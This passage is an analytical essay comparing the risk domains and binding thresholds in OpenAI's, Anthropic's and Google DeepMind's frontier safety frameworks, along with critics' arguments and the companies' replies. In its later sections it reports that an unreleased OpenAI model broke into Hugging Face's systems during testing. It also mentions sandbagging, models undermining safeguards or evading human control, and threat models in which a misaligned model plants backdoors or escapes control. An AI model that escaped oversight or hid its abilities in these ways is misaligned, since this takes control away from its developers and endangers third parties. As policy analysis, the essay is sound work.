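# Risk domains left without binding thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

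## What frontier safety frameworks are and which dangers they cover

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will deal with severe risks from its most capable models. The company names certain dangers, decides how capable a model would have to be to pose each one, and states what it will do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such documents, covers twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

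The frameworks began as voluntary policies. Since January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document to meet this and similar requirements, but both still use their voluntary frameworks to set their own standards. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, even where that differs from the law.

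The choice of dangers matters because the rest of the framework depends on it. For example, if a company has not set a threshold for persuasion, its models cannot cross one, however persuasive they become.

### How a threshold works

The biological weapons threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the framework covers every step from the danger to the response. The danger is an attack by terrorists or other non-state groups. It qualifies because it could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

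The next element is the route to harm, or threat model. For example, someone with a basic technical background wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the expert knowledge and laboratory skill, and an AI model supplies the missing help.

OpenAI rates a model High if it gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning more help than the same person could have got from the tools of 2021. The early date keeps recent chatbots out of the baseline, so a new model can't pass as harmless just because the last one was nearly as helpful. The next level, Critical, applies to a model that would enable an expert to develop a novel agent about as dangerous as the worst known ones, or that would carry out the whole engineering process itself once someone connected it to the right equipment. OpenAI uses the same two levels in its other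 domains, with High for abilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for abilities that open new ones.

The tests follow five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring, growing and preparing the agent to releasing it. Domain experts wrote questions on topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process, and other tests check whether the model can work with outside tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could extract. Each automated test has a preset score that counts as a sign that the model may have reached the level, but the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges the evidence as a whole. Before doing so, it reads the results and can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as trials in a real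 laboratory.

If the group finds that the model has reached High, OpenAI has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and, before external release, put safeguards against misuse in place. It might train the model to refuse, monitor users for suspicious requests, or restrict access to people it trusts. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

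Google DeepMind follows much the same sequence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as its main thresholds. Before general release, a model that reaches a CCL needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between two rounds of testing. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but less than severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets capability thresholds but no longer specifies in advance a list of controls for future thresholds.

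### Four grades of commitment

A company can name a danger in its framework and promise nothing about it. To compare the documents it helps to sort each domain by what the company must do once a model becomes dangerous in that respect. Four grades are enough:

- Committed: the company has set a level and attached to it, in advance, a consequence that it undertakes to carry out, such as a safeguard, a safety case, an outside review or a halt. This is a binding threshold.
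- Discretionary: the company has set a level, but it labels the level exploratory or leaves itself to decide afterwards whether any safeguard follows.
- Research only: the company studies the domain and has set no level.
- Absent: the document does not treat the danger as a domain of its own, whatever the company may do about it elsewhere.

The table applies these grades to the voluntary frameworks of OpenAI (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) and Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026). If a company's separate legal document treats a domain differently, the difference appears in the cell after a semicolon.

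| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Committed | Committed | Committed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Absent; assessed in legal document | Committed |
| Cyberattack | Committed | Absent; assessed in legal document | Committed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Absent; research only in legal document | Absent; assessed in legal document | Discretionary (exploratory CCL) |
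| Misalignment and deception | Research only; discretionary in legal document | Discretionary (risk reporting) | Discretionary (TCL) |
| Autonomous replication | Research only; discretionary in legal document | Absent | Absent |
| Automated AI research | Committed | Committed in part | Committed |

The OpenAI column may become outdated. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs.

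Some of the grades are judgement calls, and the misalignment row has the most of them. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims, or acting in ways, that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold for it applies when a company relies heavily on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage its work. But in response, Anthropic commits firmly only to describing the systems, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months anyway. Crossing the threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to do very little that it was not already doing.

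Google has a TCL for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. When a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable without them. Google's grade is harder to decide than Anthropic's, because Google also commits not to release such a model externally until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk. If an internal review counts as a consequence, that cell should be one grade higher.

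OpenAI sets no threshold for misalignment itself. It lists two relevant Research Categories, its name for domains that it studies without thresholds. These are sandbagging, where a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use, and undermining safeguards. However, a model that reaches the High threshold for cyberattack needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale.

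Anthropic is listed as "committed in part" for automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of improving AI, because only part of its response is clearly binding. If a model crosses that threshold and the public version of the Risk Report omits important information, Anthropic must have an outside party review the full text. Much of the remaining response, such as comprehensive logging of its internal AI development and ambitious security projects, overlaps with a roadmap of public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

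### Domains that moved

Companies have moved domains between these grades in both directions. OpenAI included persuasion as a category in its first framework and removed it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying and monitoring for violations. OpenAI says it removed the category because persuasion does not fit its criteria for inclusion, which centre on severe and measurable harm.

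OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped their thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI made these weapons a Research Category on the ground that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In August 2025, Anthropic's web page listed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research (Anthropic, 2025). By July 2026, the list on the same page covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind, by contrast, covers all four kinds of weapon with a single Critical Capability Level. That level depends on help with unspecified "reference scenarios", so an outsider cannot tell how much of the testing behind it concerns nuclear weapons.

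Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human support. Anthropic's first policy made it a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that called for more testing, having concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not warrant those safeguards. Anthropic's current threshold table has no row for it. OpenAI keeps it as a Research Category, and the "potential response" it lists is to convert it into a Tracked Category, OpenAI's name for a domain with thresholds. Google has no level for it either, and says only that its security measures also protect against a model that steals its own weights.

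Companies raised the status of other domains. In 2025, OpenAI moved automated AI research out of a broader "model autonomy" category and into its own category with High and Critical levels. Anthropic added misalignment to its list of thresholds between the two editions of that web page, and Google turned its exploratory misalignment domain into the TCL described above.

Anthropic's grade for cyberattack is the hardest to reconcile with the company's own statements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, yet in June Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would make frontier developers test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company cited its own model, Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major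 operating system and browser. Anthropic did respond to the danger by offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and it screens cybersecurity users on some models. But the grades measure what a company has promised in advance, and without a cyber threshold outsiders have no standard to hold Anthropic to next time.

### The second set of documents

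The legal documents fill several of the gaps, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, was written to comply with the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a far lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers four risks: cyberattack, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

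The upper two of its three tiers for cyberattack and for chemical and biological weapons closely match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. Loss of control also has three tiers, ranging from a model that deceives only when heavily prompted to one that evades human control in ways no monitoring could reliably detect. The highest tier also includes the ability to acquire resources despite active countermeasures, which is a large part of autonomous replication. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, explaining that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

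Anthropic's counterpart is its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. When Anthropic introduced it, the company listed cyberattack, the four kinds of weapon, and sabotage and loss of control, with a system of tiers for judging models against these dangers. By July 2026 the list also included harmful manipulation. At both companies, the document written for regulators lists more dangers than the one written to express the company's own priorities.

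### Exits from the top grade

Even the consequences a framework commits to can have exceptions. Under OpenAI's clause on what it calls marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a domain if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported this as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had earlier ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

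The clause is narrower than that summary suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether most of them are met, and the last is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

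Google DeepMind's framework allows broader exceptions. For each critical capability level (CCL), it recommends a level of security for the model's weights, on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Google can still approve a model that falls short of that level if it finds the security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to models of similar ability. It can also do so if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. When assessing misuse risk, Google may consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add little danger. The framework does not require Google to announce that it has relied on any of these exceptions.

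Both clauses have a sensible rationale. If a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's restrictions burden its users and protect hardly anyone. Google says openly that its security recommendations will work only if the whole field applies them. But matching other companies is a weak rule when everyone follows it. If three companies each accept the others' security as good enough, none of them has a reason under the rule to improve, and when one weakens its security, the other two may follow. OpenAI's exit clause is the better drafted of the two because it requires OpenAI to stay ahead of the laxer company rather than match it. Anthropic has addressed the same worry by separating what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

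A few less conspicuous ways around the commitments may matter as much in practice. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds but Google judges that it is still far from the CCL, the company may respond by moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test was too easy, but it means that an alert can lead to no other action. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board can reverse it. The halt at Critical ends when OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate.

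Finally, each company can rewrite its own document within a few weeks, so its commitments are less binding than the word "committed" might suggest. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of the revisions changed how it defines the threshold for automated AI research. It published its reasons each time, and judging by its changelog, several of the edits made the policy clearer or its oversight stronger.

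### What could explain the pattern

Does the pattern in the table reflect the dangers themselves, the state of measurement, or the companies' interest?

Companies set roughly the same thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and, more or less, for automated AI research, but not for cyberattack or nuclear weapons. The dangers alone don't seem to explain these differences, since a cyberattack is presumably just as harmful when the attacker uses Claude as when the attacker uses another company's model.

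The difficulty of measuring some risks explains more of the grades in the table. The weak grades are mostly in areas where researchers lack settled tests, and both OpenAI and Google call their work on manipulation exploratory. But this doesn't explain every difference, because Google has set levels for manipulation and nuclear weapons while the other two companies have not, and the science is the same for all three.

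The remaining possible explanation is self-interest. A threshold constrains a company only when a model might cross it, so a company has a reason to leave out the domains in which its models are already strong. This would fit Anthropic's lack of a cybersecurity threshold, but it does not fit OpenAI's decision to have one, because *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI placed its own model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026.

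## The case that the choice of domains keeps models below every threshold

Critics of the frameworks have taken the self-interest explanation further. No single critic sets out the whole argument, which might be called the selection argument, but assembled from several of them it goes like this:

1. Companies choose which dangers their frameworks cover and where the thresholds go.
2. They place the thresholds at abilities that current models are far from having.
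3. They leave out or downgrade the dangers in which models are already strong.
4. Therefore, a company's statement that its model has crossed no threshold is poor evidence that the model is safe.

The first premise dates back to the earliest frameworks. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, criticised scaling policies for leaving companies to manage these risks themselves, whereas companies in other fields have to provide positive evidence of safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, came closest to stating the third premise in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. She said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies deprioritised particular risks just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

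Companies also choose which models to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been given some extra training. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that it had updated the document. The framework partly supports his objection, since OpenAI says in it that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

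*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), which reviews earlier criticism, reports the complaint that companies define their levels too loosely for anyone to be sure when a model has reached one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review of the 2025 revision, gives the example of OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, which does not specify whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them.

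### Three versions of the charge

People who make this argument can mean quite different things by it, and they need different evidence for each.

Some critics suggest that companies deliberately choose domains that keep their models below every threshold. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, and the longtime critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure governs its decisions. Neither offered evidence of intent, such as internal messages or a threshold that moved right after a bad test result. OpenAI published its 2025 revision just before releasing its o3 model. That timing is suggestive, but it would matter only if o3 had exceeded the old limit on persuasion, and the critics do not show that it did.

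A milder version of the argument does not assume bad faith. A company that crosses a threshold has to spend time and money, so staff choosing between two reasonable definitions have a reason to prefer the one that lets the company release the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a related trade-off, in which a fixed limit on acceptable risk may stop a company from talking itself into accepting more risk but also gives it more reason to produce low estimates. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe the existing thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, and argue that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, its rivals come under pressure to match it.

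There is some evidence for this version of the case, which would predict that several companies make changes that mostly suit themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that Meta was the first to propose counting only harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", a narrowing that OpenAI then adopted. But companies also copy each other's stricter practices. OpenAI says that its new reports on each model's capabilities parallel a practice of Anthropic's.

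The last version concerns only effects. Whatever the reason for the choice of domains, a danger could grow without any model crossing a threshold, and one clear case would show this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes one way it could happen. Many frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with what people can do without AI. Each model then seems to add only a little risk, and companies can gradually come to accept a level of risk they would have refused at the outset.

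### Defending only against named dangers

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz objects mainly to this approach rather than to the choice of any one domain. He thinks a company that prepares only for the dangers it can describe step by step is bound to fail, because a sufficiently capable system will find a route that nobody listed. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version drops it, and OpenAI will instead revise the framework once a new danger becomes known, which Mowshowitz thinks defeats the purpose of preparing.

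Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to autonomous replication. OpenAI moved it to a research category, saying the threat models were not mature enough. He replied that autonomy was advancing rapidly, and pointed to RepliBench, a then newly released benchmark, as a sign that models were close to being able to replicate.

Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of the Low and Medium ratings. OpenAI said that they played no operational part in its work, and he admitted that any decent model would by then have been rated at least Medium. But the four levels gave outsiders some idea of how close a model was to High, whereas now a harmless model and one just below the High threshold get the same result.

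The critics disagree about these omissions. Mowshowitz accepted the downgrade of nuclear and radiological weapons and approved of the new biological thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the removal of persuasion "right" and says that the unknown-unknowns category "never made sense" and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn also thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. This complicates the selection argument, because saying that a company has left out a domain requires some agreement about what belongs in a framework.

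In August 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was odd for Anthropic's latest report to leave cyberattack out of its core threat models. He also doubted the report's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or escaping the company's control. He considered the list useful, but Anthropic had prepared for exactly those eight, so its success against them is little evidence that it could handle a ninth.

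In the same review, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He would accept a looser rule if there were good evidence for it, but he wants companies to meet a much higher bar before changing a rule when they expect a model to cross a threshold.

He also expects the reverse, that if a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rules tried to capture but technically below the threshold, the company will act as if the model had crossed it. If he is right, omitting a domain does less damage than the selection argument suggests. Outsiders would still have to rely on the company's judgement, which the thresholds were supposed to avoid.

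### The affordance analysis

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic critique of OpenAI's framework. It uses affordance theory, which describes what an object lets people do and under what conditions. A football, for example, lets people play a game only if they have found the ball, know how to play and live among others who want to play.

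Coggins and colleagues treated the framework as an object of this kind. They classified each provision by whether it allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses some action by the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Demands and refusals are the strongest in this scheme because nobody can work around them.

Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories, to see which dangers OpenAI had prioritised. OpenAI's Tracked Categories overlap with three of the 24. Another three get some research, and the remaining 18 are neither tracked nor researched. They found that the framework requests some evaluations but doesn't require any, since the chief executive controls the resources for them and can bypass the advisory group. They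 concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee mitigation of any risk.

The count depends on how the taxonomy divides risks. Its 24 categories include environmental harm, AI welfare and unequal performance across groups, while cyberattack, biological weapons and chemical weapons share a single category. The count shows that OpenAI's framework is narrow, as OpenAI intends, but not that OpenAI left out the areas in which its models were strong.

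The conclusion about guarantees offers no evidence about how companies choose their domains. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot require anything partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every voluntary policy, including one with a perfect list of dangers. The finding does support the first premise, and it is a good argument for outside regulation.

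Their more useful point is that OpenAI's criteria can exclude a danger for reasons unrelated to its size, since a danger does not have to be measurable, new or immediate to cause severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a related weakness in the domains that meet the criteria. It gave OpenAI 25% for showing in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk tolerable, and criticized the marginal-risk clause for letting other companies' conduct determine how much risk OpenAI accepts.

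### How the companies have responded

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have answered these critics by name, but both have given reasons that bear on the argument. OpenAI says only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and that it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It says other parts of its safety work cover lesser harms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

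OpenAI has a better answer to the second premise. In August 2026, it explained that it had published the first framework well before models approached these levels so that it could plan what to do when they did. This seems right, because a threshold that models had already crossed when the company wrote it would give no warning. Setting thresholds well above current models' capabilities is therefore not, by itself, a sign of bad faith.

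Later that month OpenAI made a partial concession. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach.

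OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities, and added that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". Mowshowitz had been making a similar point for over a year. But a longer list of domains would not necessarily have helped, because OpenAI had misjudged what the model could do.

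As Mowshowitz understands it, Anthropic defends leaving out cyberattack by arguing that the harm is not catastrophic enough on its own. Yet Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

### Which premise is weakest

Whatever was true in 2025, the second premise is now wrong, because current models are not below every threshold. In its review of the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the Critical threshold for cyberattack "sounds extremely high". Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met it, and in November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

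The third premise, that companies tend to drop the domains in which their models are strong, is even weaker as a general claim. Only some of the companies' decisions fit that pattern.

| Decision | Strength of the models | Fit with the premise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes persuasion (2025) | Medium for its o1 model, the highest rating it then allowed for release | Good |
| OpenAI keeps biological and chemical weapons (2025) | Also Medium for o1 | Poor |
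| OpenAI keeps cyberattack (2025) | High for later models, then Critical for Astra | Poor |
| OpenAI downgrades autonomous replication (2025) | Disputed | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops cyberattack (February 2026) | Strong by April, when it restricted Mythos Preview | Good |

The first two rows are the most informative. As Coggins and colleagues point out, OpenAI released o1 after rating it Medium both for persuasion and for biological and chemical weapons. A few months later, OpenAI removed the persuasion category and kept the one for biological and chemical weapons, so the model's strength cannot fully explain the removal.

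Anthropic's case looks worse, though the company did not abandon a working threshold. Anterola and colleagues show that in the previous version of its policy, Anthropic named cyberattack as a possible future threshold but said the exact level was not yet clear. It dropped the subject from the February version without settling it. Two months later it restricted a model over its hacking ability, which fits Mowshowitz's second prediction.

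The weakest part of the case is the claim that companies choose domains in order to avoid crossing thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It could have used that update to raise the threshold, but instead it declared Astra Critical under the old definition. By then it had also paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and accepted monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, although the Hugging Face breach was part of the reason. A single crossing, even one this disruptive, can't show that no domain was left out to avoid a threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy of avoiding crossings.

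The argument is much stronger as a claim about effects. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and its framework had no threshold for misalignment. OpenAI could have truthfully said that no model had crossed its top threshold, but people would have learned nothing about the danger from that statement.

The version of the critics' case about incentives is plausible but unproven, and OpenAI's rewrite of its framework will be a fair test of it. The case will be much stronger if OpenAI raises the Critical threshold for cyberattack now that a model has met it, or drops another domain as its models approach that domain's threshold. Adding a binding threshold for misalignment would weaken it.

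## The case for limiting thresholds to severe and measurable dangers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both deliberately keep their lists of dangers short. The best argument for this is that thresholds take a lot of resources and work only where a company can describe the catastrophe and test whether a model could cause it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

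- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible path leads to harm above OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: with the tools of 2021, the same kind of attacker could not have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost.
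- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The "net new" criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because an old kind of harm can count as new if its scale is new. Criminals were breaking into computers long before 2021, but the risk from a model that let three people run as many attacks as a large gang would still qualify.

The severity criterion is much more demanding than the threshold in OpenAI's legal document, which is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the criterion requires roughly 40 times as many casualties or 200 times as much damage.

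The last criterion can exclude a danger of any size. Suppose AI-assisted fraud cost the world $300 billion over ten years. That total would count as severe, but the losses would build up slowly, and banks and governments could respond as they did. Excluding such harms makes sense if thresholds are meant to force preparation for events that allow no time to react, but it makes less sense when a slow harm also weakens society's ability to respond.

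### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI's downgrade of nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category shows how the criteria work. A nuclear explosion in a city would be severe and instantaneous. It would also be net new if a model enabled a terrorist group without state backing to cause it, since no such group could build a nuclear weapon with the tools available in 2021.

It is less clear how plausible a nuclear attack is. OpenAI points out that even a group with the right knowledge would need fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, which makes an attack less likely but not impossible.

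The nuclear category mainly fails the measurability criterion. OpenAI does not name it, but its argument about classified information is about testing. Testers would need a security clearance to tell whether a model's advice on a nuclear design was correct, and they could not then freely share the answer with OpenAI.

This reasoning applies poorly to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't require a secret bomb design. Their danger may instead be too limited to warrant a threshold. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe and prioritizes them in its research.

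OpenAI says that it reviews its Research Categories periodically, and that its Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the evidence justifies a change to the framework. Justifying a change for nuclear weapons would presumably take tests that government experts with security clearances helped to write and score. But OpenAI has set no deadline for promoting the category and no standard of evidence for doing so. If a model turned out to have the ability, OpenAI's listed response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, not to create a threshold.

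In the meantime, OpenAI builds safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons and tests how reliably its models refuse them. The category therefore has some protection, but OpenAI has not committed to do more once its models reach a specific level of ability.

### How Google DeepMind derives its thresholds

Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause that harm. For example, one path to a major cyberattack might require a model to find an unknown flaw, write a program that exploits it, and stay hidden in the network. If every step is necessary, a model that fails at one cannot complete the path, so testers can concentrate on the hardest step.

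Google uses this logic to approve models. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities that the severe scenarios require. This reasoning holds only if Google has found all the important paths to those scenarios, so Mowshowitz's objection about unlisted paths also applies.

The published levels also show little of the analysis behind them. Google's cyber CCL is a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". This describes the result rather than the abilities that lead to it, and Google doesn't quantify "severe". OpenAI's thresholds are easier to check. Outsiders can at least argue about whether a model has met one of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical in cyberattack, as restated in September 2026: developing working exploits for unknown flaws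 of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.

Google's approach is better for dangers that are uncertain or slow. Its framework can include dangers that are not measurable, and it sets a provisional level for manipulation while research is at an early stage. Google considers how quickly harm would unfold when deciding how much security a model needs, whereas OpenAI considers it when deciding whether a danger gets a threshold at all.

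### Thresholds that nobody can measure

The events of August 2026 support OpenAI's insistence on measurement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. In response, OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model. OpenAI said this requirement paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met the new standard.

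This kind of caution is practical only with good tests. Suppose OpenAI had a Critical threshold for nuclear weapons but no test that could show a model to be below it. If it treated every model as Critical unless it could rule that out, all its capable models would count as Critical, including harmless ones, and development would have to halt. If it waited for positive proof, no model would ever count as Critical. Any rule in between would depend on the judgement of whoever was deciding at the time. This is a strong argument for the measurability criterion, perhaps OpenAI's best.

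The problem is that when OpenAI doesn't know whether a model is dangerous in a tracked domain, it tightens its controls, but in a research domain its main commitment is to do more research. A danger can be hard to measure because the relevant knowledge is secret or because a model may hide its abilities. Neither makes the danger smaller, and the possibility of hidden abilities is arguably a reason for more caution.

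However, a company can take precautions without a full threshold. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required its new monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tests that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. This requirement depends on a model's general ability, which is much easier to establish than its willingness or ability to escape control. OpenAI could take a similar approach to nuclear weapons risks, for example by asking government experts with security clearances to examine every model above a certain level of general ability.

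Poor measurement is therefore a good reason not to make a vague threshold trigger a halt, but it does little to justify having no automatic response at all.

### Spreading the tests too thin

Another argument for limiting thresholds to a few domains is that testing takes time and skilled people. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Every additional domain requires another threat model and another set of evaluations for each major release.

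SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates the work involved in a single domain. SecureBio, which independently tested the model's biological capabilities, received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

That effort found that one layer of protection was much weaker than in earlier models. When SecureBio tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, it rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might not have been exposed. A quick check across ten domains could easily have missed the weakness.

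But a longer list would not require testing every domain this deeply. OpenAI already saves its slower tests for models that seem to need them, and Google uses lighter checks to decide whether an updated model needs a full assessment. Until a model came close to a new threshold, the extra domain would mostly require the initial research and a set of automated tests. The companies are also partly responsible for the shortage of time, since they decide how often to release models and how many people to hire to test them.

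### Harms that other policies cover

Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the company's framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Usage rules, refusals and investigations of misuse cover many of the other risks, including persuasion. This approach is reasonable for most everyday harms, such as spam, because a company can correct a bad policy after it sees the results.

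The argument is harder to apply to mid-sized harms. An attack that killed 500 people would probably fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's safety framework, but it would be ten times the bar in the company's legal document. Although the legal document sets a lower bar for harm, it uses the same definitions as the framework for the biological and chemical weapons capabilities that trigger a response.

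A possible defence is that the same ability could lead to 50 deaths or 5,000, depending on the attacker's luck. But Google added an intermediate level, the Tracked Capability Level. If a model reaches this level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, an internal body must accept the remaining risk before external release, but Google doesn't require a full safety case.

### Exceptions to the criteria

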